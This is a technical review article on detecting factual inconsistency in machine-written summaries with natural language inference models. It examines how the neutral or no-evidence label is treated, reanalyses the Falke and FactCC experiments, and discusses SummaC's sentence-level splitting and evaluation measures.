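# Using natural language inference data to detect factual inconsistency, and the problem of the no-evidence label

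## What inference models and consistency detectors are each asked to decide

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. A model receives both texts and returns one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Contradiction means that the hypothesis cannot be true if the premise is. Neutral means that the premise neither establishes the hypothesis nor rules it out.

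Factual-consistency detection arose because language models write fluent summaries containing claims that the source document does not support. A detector's job is to find those claims. This task looks so much like NLI that researchers have long tried to build consistency detectors from NLI data, which is also far more plentiful. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released 570,152 labelled sentence pairs in a single corpus, SNLI. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues noted in *SUMMAC* (2021) that datasets of summaries annotated for consistency typically hold two thousand examples at most.

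Much of the difficulty comes from the neutral label. A basic detector only has to determine whether the source supports a claim, so some datasets merge neutral and contradiction while others keep them separate. A model trained on a mix of datasets that ignores this difference can learn to treat claims that are merely missing from the source as contradicted by it.

### One premise, three hypotheses

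To build SNLI, Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 crowdworkers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, the workers wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The table lists the example's three hypotheses, each with the verdict a consistency detector should reach if the premise were a source document and the hypothesis a sentence from its summary.

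| Hypothesis | NLI label | Consistency verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Consistent |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | Inconsistent |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | Inconsistent |

The dogs may well be puppies, and there may be a stick, but nothing in the caption settles either point.

"Follows from" is looser here than in logic. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, quotes guidelines from an early entailment challenge under which annotators were to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. The SNLI instructions also let workers use their knowledge of the world. The line between entailment and neutral therefore depends on how much knowledge a reader may bring to the premise, and people disagree about where it falls. When four more annotators labelled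 each of about 57,000 SNLI pairs, at least three of the five labels matched in 98% of cases, but all five matched in only 58%. Agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

Whether two sentences are labeled neutral or contradictory depends on whether they are assumed to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral otherwise. SNLI mostly avoids this problem because the premise and hypothesis describe the same photograph, so a sentence about dogs on a couch contradicts one about dogs in a field. The same assumption normally holds for a summary, which is meant to report the events in its source.

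### Consistency is not truth

A generated text is factually consistent when its source supports all of its claims, whether or not those claims are true in the world. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) chose this strict definition for *TRUE*, a comparison of consistency metrics on eleven datasets. They reasoned that judgements about the real world depend on what the judge knows and believes, while the source is the same for everyone. The definition does not cover opinions and small talk.

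Under this definition, a summary can be what Laban and colleagues call accurate but inconsistent. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example from a BBC article about the politician Zac Goldsmith, who had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary placed the election in 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. A true statement can even contradict its source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input text dates Google's founding to 2001, and the model gives the correct year, 1998. That answer is unfaithful to the input, whereas 2001 would have been consistent with it despite being false.

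As the table shows, entailment therefore corresponds to consistent, and neutral and contradiction both correspond to inconsistent. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested whether NLI models could pick the most correct of several candidate summaries. They explain in a footnote that information absent from the document would be neutral in NLI terms but is still unwelcome in a summary, because the document should entail everything in the summary. Their crowdworkers accordingly marked a sentence incorrect if it contradicted the article or added something to it.

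Maynez and colleagues argued for a less strict rule, under which a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and still factual. They wrote that a summary should ideally be entailed by its document, or perhaps neutral to it, but should never contradict it. However, over 90% of the added material they found in machine summaries was wrong, which weakened the case for leniency. Laban and colleagues relied on that finding when they put all unsupported content under a single "inconsistent" label.

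For current systems, "absent, therefore almost certainly false" seems to be a poor rule. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, annotated 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and other models. About 12% were fabricated, meaning that neither the document nor outside knowledge supported them, and about 3% contradicted the document. Another 9% followed from the document only when the annotators added outside knowledge. One such sentence said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament, where the article described him wearing a green jacket, the winner's prize. Strictly, the fabricated sentences and the ones needing outside knowledge are all neutral, so roughly two in five neutral sentences were sound. The 2020 study judged one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and the 2025 study judged single sentences from longer summaries, so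 the figures are not directly comparable.

The strict rule works badly when the goal is to judge truth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that a reference does not support from claims that it contradicts. For a reference text R and a claim c, R ⊨ c means that the reference supports the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. The condition R ⊭ c, that the reference does not support the claim, is weaker than R ⊨ ¬c because it also holds for claims that the reference leaves open. Valjakka and colleagues ran a large NLI model over 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, with the short reference answer as premise, and compared its verdicts with human labels for factual correctness. The model disagreed with the humans on 474 answers, and in 468 of those cases it flagged an answer that the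 annotator had accepted. The annotators judged whether an answer was true, while the model tested whether the reference supported it, and when the reference is only a few words long, almost any true elaboration is neutral. Valjakka and colleagues exempt summarisation from their criticism because a summary should often be judged against its source.

### Distorted content and added content

Summarisation research divides errors differently from NLI, though readers often treat the two divisions as the same. Maynez and colleagues sorted unsupported content by where it came from. Intrinsic errors misuse material from the source, for instance by attaching one person's role to another, while extrinsic errors add material that the source does not contain. Across four summarisation systems and the journalists' own summaries, they found extrinsic errors in 63% to 73% of summaries and intrinsic ones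 in 7% to 20%.

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, redefined an intrinsic error as one that the source contradicts and an extrinsic error as one that is neutral to the source. A similar reading became standard in later work, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). It works as a rule of thumb because rearranged source material often contradicts the original, and invented material often concerns something the source does not mention.

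Exceptions are easy to find, though, even in the papers that drew the distinction. One summary in the study by Maynez and colleagues described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. They classed this as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty, but they objected only that the article does not confirm it, which makes it neutral. Huang and colleagues illustrate intrinsic errors with a source in which Jenny likes dancing and Bob likes playing football, and a summary in which Jenny likes playing football. The summary mixes up the source but does not contradict it, since Jenny may like both.

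An extrinsic error can also be a contradiction. In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the source reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly has died aged 92, and the summary gives her age as 87. The error is extrinsic because the number 87 appears nowhere in the source passage, but it also contradicts the age given there. Other cases are borderline. Huang and colleagues offer as their neutral example a summary in which an earthquake kills at least seven people, although the source mentions "no immediate reports of injuries or damage." The source does not strictly rule out the deaths, because reports might come later, but many annotators would call the summary a contradiction.

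Where content comes from is thus a separate question from how it relates logically to the source, so an intrinsic or extrinsic tag is not a safe substitute for an NLI label. The terms have also changed meaning since. In *The Map of Misbelief*, an extrinsic hallucination is content with no grounding in the model's training data, whatever the input text contains. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences in results across hallucination benchmarks partly reflect different definitions of hallucination.

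### Why a user may want the two negatives apart

A single "inconsistent" label is enough for deciding whether to publish a summary, but an editor repairing the summary needs to know whether the source contradicts a claim or just doesn't support it. If the source contradicts the claim, it usually also supplies the correction, as when Schlafly's 87 becomes 92. If the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the editor must find another source or remove the claim. For this reason, some consistency detectors keep neutral as a separate output, called "no evidence".

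The difference also appears in annotation. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators marked the erroneous words inside each refuted claim, but marked the whole claim for every other label. Unlike a refuted claim, a claim without evidence often has no particular place where it goes wrong.

Treating an addition as a distortion, or the reverse, can make a summary worse. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a system that replaced invented names with names from the source. Sometimes the source contained no correct name, and a wrong replacement turned an addition into a distortion. The opposite mistake is to delete a claim that a simple correction would have fixed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents and found 53 that the agents' files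 did not support as stated. In 47 of these cases, the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic; the other 6 values were not in the files. A reader who saw only the word "unsupported" might have assumed that the agents had made the numbers up.

Current tools do not always separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it does not address. The citation checker in *SemanticCite* (2025) labels both "unsupported". Even a correctly applied no-evidence label does not settle whether a claim is true. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) points out that such a claim may be a true fact missing from the evidence or a fluent falsehood.

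### Two measures of a detector

Most consistency benchmarks record only whether a text is consistent, and the balance between consistent and inconsistent texts varies widely. Across the six datasets that Laban and colleagues gathered, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. On the dataset with the highest share, a program that labels every summary consistent would be right about 90% of the time but would detect no inconsistencies.

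Balanced accuracy removes that advantage. It is the average of the accuracy on consistent examples and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. If a detector correctly passes 81 of 90 consistent summaries and correctly flags 4 of 10 inconsistent ones, its plain accuracy is 85%, which is worse than the 90% of the program that passes everything. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 40%, or 65%. The program that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, which is no better than guessing.

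Balanced accuracy requires a yes or no for each summary, but most detectors produce a score, so someone must choose a cut-off. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require one. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen consistent example above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with ties counting half, and guessing again gives 50%. Suppose that three consistent summaries score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The consistent summary scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. Balanced accuracy is also 83% with a cut-off at 0.65, but it falls to 58% with a cut-off at 0.5, while the AUC does not change. A detector can therefore rank summaries well and still make poor decisions. Honovich and colleagues used AUC as their main measure, and they note that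 it is the same whether the detector is meant to detect consistent or inconsistent texts.

Neither measure, computed on two classes, shows whether a detector confuses neutral with contradiction. A detector that labeled the example of the puppies and their stick a contradiction, and the example of the pets on the couch neutral, would score 100% on both measures, because both labels count as inconsistent. The mistake shows up only in separate figures for each class, such as recall, the share of a class's examples that the detector finds. Ding and colleagues reported such figures alongside balanced accuracy for the language models they prompted with their full set of labels.

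## Testing an unmodified inference model on summaries

The simplest way to build a consistency detector is to give an existing NLI model the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Two studies from 2019 tried versions of this, and later papers often cite them as evidence that NLI does not transfer to summaries. Falke and colleagues found that NLI models could not reliably pick a correct summary from several candidates. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues) found that models trained on NLI data were barely better than guessing at detecting inconsistent sentences.

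Later citations overstate both results. Within about a year, stronger models closed most of the gap to human performance on one of Falke's tests. Kryściński and colleagues deleted all the neutral examples before training their NLI models.

### Choosing among candidate summaries

Falke and colleagues used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with short summaries. Summarisation systems usually keep many candidate wordings as they generate text, so they can produce several summaries of one article. The researchers planned to score each candidate with an NLI model and choose the highest-scoring one.

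Let N(d, s) be the model's probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence s. A candidate S with sentences s₁ to sₙ, summarising document D, receives the score

σ(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ max_{d ∈ D} N(d, sⱼ)

The formula scores each summary sentence by the highest support it gets from any single source sentence, then averages these scores over the summary. A two-sentence summary whose sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 therefore gets 0.65. The maximum reflects the idea that one supporting source sentence is enough, but it penalises a correct summary sentence that combines two source sentences. The average also fits poorly with the human labels, because Falke and colleagues counted a summary as incorrect if even one of its sentences was incorrect. With averaging, a summary with two well-supported sentences and one false one can outscore a correct summary with middling support throughout.

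They collected five candidate summaries for each of 200 validation documents. Reranking could make a difference for the 107 documents whose candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries. They tried five NLI models. BERT, the newest, had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before its NLI training. Some models learned NLI from SNLI's photo captions and others from MNLI, a similar dataset covering several genres. The table gives each model's accuracy on its own NLI data, how often reranking put an incorrect summary first, and how often the model failed a simpler sentence-pair test, described below.

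| Model | NLI training data | NLI accuracy | Incorrect summary ranked first | Sentence pairs misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | – | – | 42.1% | – |
| Random order | – | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| DA | SNLI | 86.4% | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| SSE | MNLI | 73.7% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.5% | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MNLI | 70.3% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | MNLI | 83.6% | 28.0% | 35.9% |
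| Crowdworkers | – | – | – | 16.1% |

Reranking with BERT reduced the number of documents whose top-ranked summary was incorrect from 45 to 30. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one in 25 cases and did the reverse in 10. If reranking had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, which is good evidence that BERT helped.

On the test set, Falke and colleagues used ESIM to rerank 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Laban and colleagues cite this study for the finding that NLI reranking can increase consistency errors. However, ESIM was an older design, used because the fine-tuned BERT was not available when the summaries were manually checked. ESIM fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 69% of the time. The test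 gives no sign that ESIM helped and only weak evidence that reranking does harm, and it did not include BERT.

### Sentence pairs and lexical overlap

The simpler test did not require searching an article or averaging over a summary. Falke and colleagues assembled 373 triples, each containing a source sentence and two summary sentences about the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A model misordered a pair of summary sentences if it gave the incorrect one an entailment probability at least as high as the correct one's. ESIM did best of the models, misordering 32.4% of the pairs, and BERT misordered 35.9%. Crowdworkers misordered 16.1%.

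In one triple, the source was about a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife, which had opened to visitors the day after his death. The correct summary sentence was that the home was built for the couple. The incorrect one was "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing." All five models gave the incorrect sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and four scored it higher than the correct one. BERT scored the correct sentence slightly higher, at 99% to 96%, so it passed the ranking test, but as a detector it would have accepted the incorrect sentence at any cut-off below 96%.

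Every word of the false sentence appears in the source. Falke and colleagues pointed to earlier evidence that NLI models use lexical overlap, the number of shared words, as a shortcut for predicting entailment. This works well enough on many NLI examples, but summarisation systems often make errors by joining the wrong pieces of a source sentence, and the result still shares almost all its words with the source.

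Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, tested a less crude measure of overlap. They counted how many of the grammatical links between words in the summary sentence also occur in the source. In the Fraser example, "built" and "inspection" both occur in the source, but only the false sentence links them. Without using an NLI model, this count ordered 74.8% of the 373 pairs correctly, slightly more than a BERT model trained on MNLI did.

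The shortcut persists in newer models. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) compared several NLI-based scoring methods and found that all gave relatively high entailment scores to sentences with a wrong reference, such as a pronoun pointing to the wrong person. The paper describes the underlying NLI model as biased towards copied wording.

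### What stronger models did on the same pairs

Two groups repeated the sentence-pair test in 2020 with models trained on MNLI. Goyal and Durrett's BERT misordered 27.7% of the pairs. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes and Herudek (2020) reported 28.7% for theirs. Both models did clearly better than Falke's BERT. Barrantes and Herudek could not explain the difference but guessed that it came from the implementation. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, misordered between 21% and 22% in both studies. ELECTRA, another successor, misordered 18.0%, less than two percentage points more than the crowdworkers.

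Barrantes and Herudek also continued training on ANLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool existing models. This lowered RoBERTa's error rate to 17.4%. In about two-thirds of the remaining errors, the two entailment probabilities were within roughly 10% of each other. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one pair, the "correct" sentence differs from the "incorrect" one only by having "the" before "departmental elections".

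As Goyal and Durrett trained an ELECTRA model on MNLI, its accuracy on MNLI rose steadily while its accuracy on the summary pairs swung widely. They concluded that entailment and factuality are fundamentally different problems. That seems too strong, because the same kind of model came close to human performance on this test. The test has only 373 pairs, many of them near-ties, so small changes in a model can reverse many decisions. The swings do show that a high MNLI score is a poor reason to prefer one version of a model over another for checking summaries.

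### FactCC and the models it beat

Kryściński and colleagues argued that comparing single sentences was not enough, because support for a claim may be spread across an article. They wanted a model that would read the whole article along with one summary sentence. No suitable training set existed, so they made one by altering sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles with automatic rules.

| Alteration | Original wording | Altered wording | Label |
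|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | some 200 badges his department has handed out | about 200 badges issued by his department | Consistent |
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife | Inconsistent |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted | Inconsistent |
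| Noise | Snow was predicted | Snow was was predicted | Unchanged |

The paraphrases came from translating a sentence into another language and back. The substitute names and numbers came from the same article, so the swaps introduced none that the source didn't contain. The process produced about a million examples, half of them inconsistent, and FactCC is a BERT model trained on them.

For comparison with their own model, FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT separately on MNLI and on FEVER, a fact-verification dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. They tested all three models on 503 sentences from machine-written summaries, which they had labelled themselves after crowdworkers disagreed too often. Balanced accuracy was 51.51% for the MNLI model, 52.07% for the FEVER model and 74.15% for FactCC. In the conference version of the paper (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues,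 2020), the figures were 51.39% for the MNLI model and 72.65% for FactCC.

The MNLI and FEVER models scored near 50% because they passed almost every sentence, not because they answered at random. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 62 of the 503 sentences are inconsistent. The 2019 version also reports F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are inconsistent with the share of inconsistent sentences that are flagged. F1 was about 0.09 for the MNLI and FEVER models and 0.51 for FactCC. These numbers imply that the MNLI and FEVER models each caught about 3 of the 62 errors and called nearly every other sentence consistent. FactCC caught 36 but also flagged 43 consistent sentences.

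Models that flagged so little might still have ranked the sentences usefully, but neither version of the paper reports the AUC, which would show whether they did.

### The removal of neutral examples

Before training the comparison models, Kryściński and colleagues removed every neutral example from MNLI and every "not enough information" example from FEVER. They mention this in one sentence and give fair comparison as the reason. FactCC has two labels, consistent and inconsistent, and the removal left the other models with two as well.

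Merging the neutral class with contradiction would also have left two labels. Because neutral was removed instead, the models learned only to tell entailment from contradiction, but at test time they still had to put any neutral claim into one of those two classes.

Later papers tend to omit this. Laban and colleagues write that "out-of-the-box NLI models" obtained 52% accuracy, and *FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) uses the same term for the models in this experiment. An out-of-the-box MNLI model has three labels and was trained on many neutral examples. The figures of 51% and 52% therefore do not measure how well ordinary NLI models detect inconsistency.

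There is a good case that the removal mattered little, given the errors in the test set. Kryściński and colleagues observed that most errors in machine summaries involved wrong names, numbers and pronouns. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) examined 50 of the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Kryściński and colleagues had collected. They found that most errors came from compressing or merging source sentences, and that summaries rarely contained invented material. A model that has learned to recognise contradictions should catch many wrong numbers, such as a date of 1970 for the game Space Invaders when the article gives the late 1970s. FactCC reached 74% even though its training data also contained almost no invented material.

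But as in the earlier example of Jenny and Bob, mixing up names does not always produce a contradiction. In one test article, a publicist called Angela Moore reports that the musician B.B. King is at home resting with his grandchildren. In the summary, Moore is the one resting at home. Nothing in the article rules that out, so the claim is strictly neutral, although an annotator who assumes that both sentences are about the same person resting might call it a contradiction. In another article, North Korea accuses Mexico of illegally holding a cargo ship. In the summary, North Korea accuses Mexico of using the ship, which the article doesn't rule out either.

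FactCC's training data labelled swaps of this kind as inconsistent even when the original sentence did not rule out the altered one. The negative class in the MNLI and FEVER models contained only contradictions. Removing the neutral examples deprived these models of the training data closest to many of these errors, which gave FactCC an advantage in what was described as a "fair comparison".

Experiments that kept the neutral examples give somewhat better but still poor results. Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI with neutral and contradiction merged, and tested it on all 1,431 sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had annotated, including their validation set. Given whole articles, it reached a balanced accuracy of 57% to 58%. Laban and colleagues used the entailment probability of a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, with a cut-off chosen on validation data, and reached 61.3% on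 the 503 test sentences. These results support the practical advice that a reader might take from the 2019 paper, not to give a whole article to an MNLI model and trust its answer, although the figure of 52% exaggerates the problem.

### Which explanations the experiments can separate

The two studies and their follow-ups suggest five reasons for the poor results: weak models, unfamiliar genres, long texts, missing neutral examples and reliance on lexical overlap.

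The evidence is clearest for weak models. With MNLI as the training data for both models, Goyal and Durrett found error rates on Falke's sentence pairs of 27.7% for BERT and 18.0% for ELECTRA. Most of the gap to human performance on those pairs therefore came from model quality.

The same result is evidence against genre being a major obstacle. ELECTRA came close to the crowdworkers on news sentences without any training on CNN/DailyMail. Falke and colleagues had suggested that models trained on captions and on MNLI's mix of genres might struggle with news, and Kryściński and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their own results. Genre may still matter for whole articles. FactCC did better than the MNLI model, but its training data matched the test in genre, text length and type of error, so its advantage can't be attributed to genre alone.

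Text length cannot explain the failures on Falke's pairs, since each premise there is a single sentence. It is more likely to explain the failures on the FactCC test. In 2020, Kryściński and colleagues ran their MNLI model, trained without neutral examples, on Falke's pairs, and it ordered 67.9% of them correctly. The same model had scored 51.39% on whole articles from the same news collection. The difference could be due to length, since Utama and colleagues put the average premise at 22 words in MNLI and 546 in the FactCC data. It could also be due to the cut-off, which ranking two sentences does not require. Laban and colleagues made length their main explanation, and Utama's RoBERTa model improved from 57% to 72% when given articles in pieces.

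Lexical overlap probably contributed to both sets of results. Utama and colleagues grouped the FactCC sentences by how much they copied from the article. A model trained on both MNLI and FactCC data fell to nearly 50% on a group with very high overlap, mostly because it accepted false sentences that looked copied. The 2020 version of the FactCC paper adds a test on XSum, the heavily rephrased BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The order reversed there, with 59.92% for the MNLI model, 55.23% for the FEVER model and 54.11% for FactCC. A model that had never seen a neutral example did better on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, even though most errors in XSum summaries add material that the article lacks, which should have made them harder for it. Perhaps it did better because false sentences in XSum share fewer words with the source.

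None of these experiments isolates the effect of removing neutral examples. On Falke's pairs, the MNLI model trained without them misordered 32.1%, while the three BERT models trained with them misordered 27.7%, 28.7% and 35.9%. The differences between implementations are larger than any effect removing them might have had. On the FactCC data, the models trained with neutral examples scored six to ten points higher, but they also used RoBERTa instead of BERT. A clean test would be to train the same model on MNLI three times, with neutral examples removed, merged with contradiction, and kept separate, and compare the results on the same summaries.

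## Splitting the source and the summary into units

Length is the easiest possible cause to address when NLI models fail on whole articles, because a program can split the articles up. Single sentences are about the right size. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that sentences from the summarisation sources they used average 30 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 28 for MNLI premises and 17 for SNLI premises.

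Laban and colleagues built their detector, SummaC, to split the source and the summary into sentences, so that its inputs are about as long as the text pairs NLI models are trained on. Splitting greatly improved one NLI model and made almost no difference to another. It also creates a problem for the no-evidence label, because a claim that rests on two source sentences looks neutral when the model compares it with each sentence separately.

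### Scoring every pair of sentences

The basic version of SummaC needs no training beyond the NLI model's own. It splits the source and the summary into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair of source and summary sentences. It then combines the results with Falke's formula, which takes the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages these values. The table shows an example from the paper with four source sentences and three summary sentences.

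| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3, or 0.67. No source sentence supports the third summary sentence, and without that sentence the score would be 0.985. When the same NLI model received the whole source and the whole summary at once, it gave entailment a probability of 0.91, so the unsupported sentence had little effect on the result.

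The main change since Falke's 2019 study was the NLI model. Laban and colleagues assembled a benchmark on which the method reaches an average balanced accuracy of 72.1% with their best model, but only 56.9% with DA, one of the models in Falke's study.

Averaging the sentence scores can still hide a single false sentence. But when Laban and colleagues used the lowest score instead, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%, probably because one mistakenly low score is then enough to mark a consistent summary as inconsistent.

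The maximum has a similar weakness, because one mistaken high score can make an unsupported sentence appear supported. A second version of SummaC therefore uses all the scores in a column. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal bins and counts how many scores fall into each. With five bins instead of 50, the first column of the example becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the third becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small trained layer converts each histogram into a score for its summary sentence, and the method averages these scores. The layer has so few weights that 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples were enough to train it, and the NLI model stays unchanged.

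The benchmark consists of six datasets of annotated news summaries, each with its own cut-off. The learned version of SummaC averaged 74.4%, while the best earlier method, QuestEval, averaged 69.4%. QuestEval checks whether the source and the summary give the same answers to automatically generated questions. SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval and 6,200 for an MNLI model reading whole texts. SummaC's results varied widely between datasets. The basic version scored 83.8% on the FactCC test sentences but only 58.4% on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated.

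The published figures for the basic version are not quite fair, because Laban and colleagues chose its cut-offs on the test data. They confirmed this to Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), who report it in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*. The method still performed well when Glover and colleagues chose the cut-offs on validation data and used the entailment probability as the score, reaching 75.1%.

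### How much splitting recovers

Laban and colleagues also varied the granularity, from whole texts to single sentences. They compared a model trained on MNLI with one trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset based on Wikipedia. The table gives average balanced accuracy on the benchmark. The learned version has no results for whole sources because it uses a histogram of scores, and an undivided source gives only one score.

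| Source unit | Summary unit | MNLI, basic | MNLI, learned | MNLI + VitaminC, basic | MNLI + VitaminC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | – | 72.1% | – |
| Whole text | Sentence | 57.4% | – | 73.1% | – |
| Paragraph | Whole text | 59.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Two sentences | Whole text | 64.0% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 71.3% |
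| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Sentence | Whole text | 58.7% | 61.1% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

Splitting the source and the summary into sentences raises the MNLI model from 56.4% to 70.3% without further training. The model reaches 73.5% with the learned version and two-sentence source units. The model trained on both MNLI and VitaminC scores 72.1% on whole texts and on sentence pairs.

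On whole texts, switching models adds 15.7 points, while splitting the texts for the MNLI model adds 13.9. Doing both is no better than switching models alone. Length mismatch can't fully explain the earlier failures, because the second model works on whole articles even though VitaminC's premises average only 43 tokens.

The starting score is a little uncertain, because the paper's main comparison lists an MNLI model reading whole texts at 61.3%, not 56.4%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Starting from the higher figure, splitting adds 9.0 points and switching models adds 10.8, so the two gains are still similar.

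The improvement may not be due to VitaminC, because the two models also have different architectures. According to the paper's appendix, the MNLI model is a RoBERTa and the one trained on both datasets is an ALBERT, another relative of BERT. The main text groups both under "BERT Large".

Glover and colleagues compared three models, using one summary sentence at a time as the hypothesis and varying only the premise. They truncated whole articles to 500 tokens.

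| Premise | RoBERTa, MNLI | RoBERTa, ANLI | ALBERT, MNLI + VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source sentence | 74.3% | 72.7% | 75.1% |
| Best-scoring source sentences, joined | 69.6% | 73.2% | 76.1% |
| Whole article | 58.8% | 60.6% | 76.4% |

The three models are within three points of each other on single sentences but almost 18 points apart on whole articles, so splitting mainly helps models that handle long premises badly. Training on somewhat longer premises doesn't seem to fix this, since ANLI's premises average 80 tokens and the model trained on it did hardly better than the MNLI model. Both models that failed on whole articles are RoBERTas, so the architecture may matter as much as the data. Testing this would require training one architecture on both sets of data.

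Laban and colleagues recommend splitting both texts into sentences, but that setting is not the best in any column of their results. Two-sentence source units do better in three columns and whole articles do better in the fourth, by a point or less in each case. Making the summary units larger than the source units is much worse, because a single source sentence rarely supports a summary of several sentences. Comparing single source sentences with whole summaries lowers the MNLI and VitaminC model's score to 68.4%, below its score with no splitting.

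### Which NLI training set works best

SNLI gave the weakest results of the training sets that Laban and colleagues compared. In the most direct comparison, between two large RoBERTa models, the one trained on SNLI scored 66.6% with the basic method and 62.4% with the learned one, while the one trained on MNLI scored 70.9% and 73.0%. Laban and colleagues attribute SNLI's weaker results to its photo captions, which are unlike news. SNLI's premises are also barely half as long as a typical news sentence, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

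A large ALBERT trained only on VitaminC scored 71.1% and 72.8%, and adding MNLI raised its scores to 72.1% and 74.4%. Among smaller models, the one trained on MNLI alone scored 69.5% with the basic method, while the one trained on both MNLI and VitaminC scored 67.9%. These smaller models also differed in architecture, so the ranking of training sets below the top is not very reliable.

### Claims that no single sentence supports

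Suppose a source contains the sentences "Maria Lopez joined the bank in 2015" and "She left three years later to run a charity." A summary states that Lopez left the bank in 2018. The first sentence doesn't mention her leaving, and the second gives neither her name nor a date. Neutral is the correct label for both, so even with a better sentence-level NLI model, SummaC will give a low score to a claim that the source entails.

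Contradictions can be missed in the same way. If the summary gave 2020 as the year Lopez left, each source sentence would still be neutral to the claim, although together they contradict it. A yes-or-no detector gets only the missed entailment wrong, since it counts both neutral and contradiction as inconsistent. A detector with a no-evidence label wrongly adds both cases to the no-evidence class.

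*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* estimated from word overlap that 18% to 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine several source sentences. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences did not fit within a five-sentence window. In most cases from government reports and chemistry papers, they were spread over 15 sentences or more.

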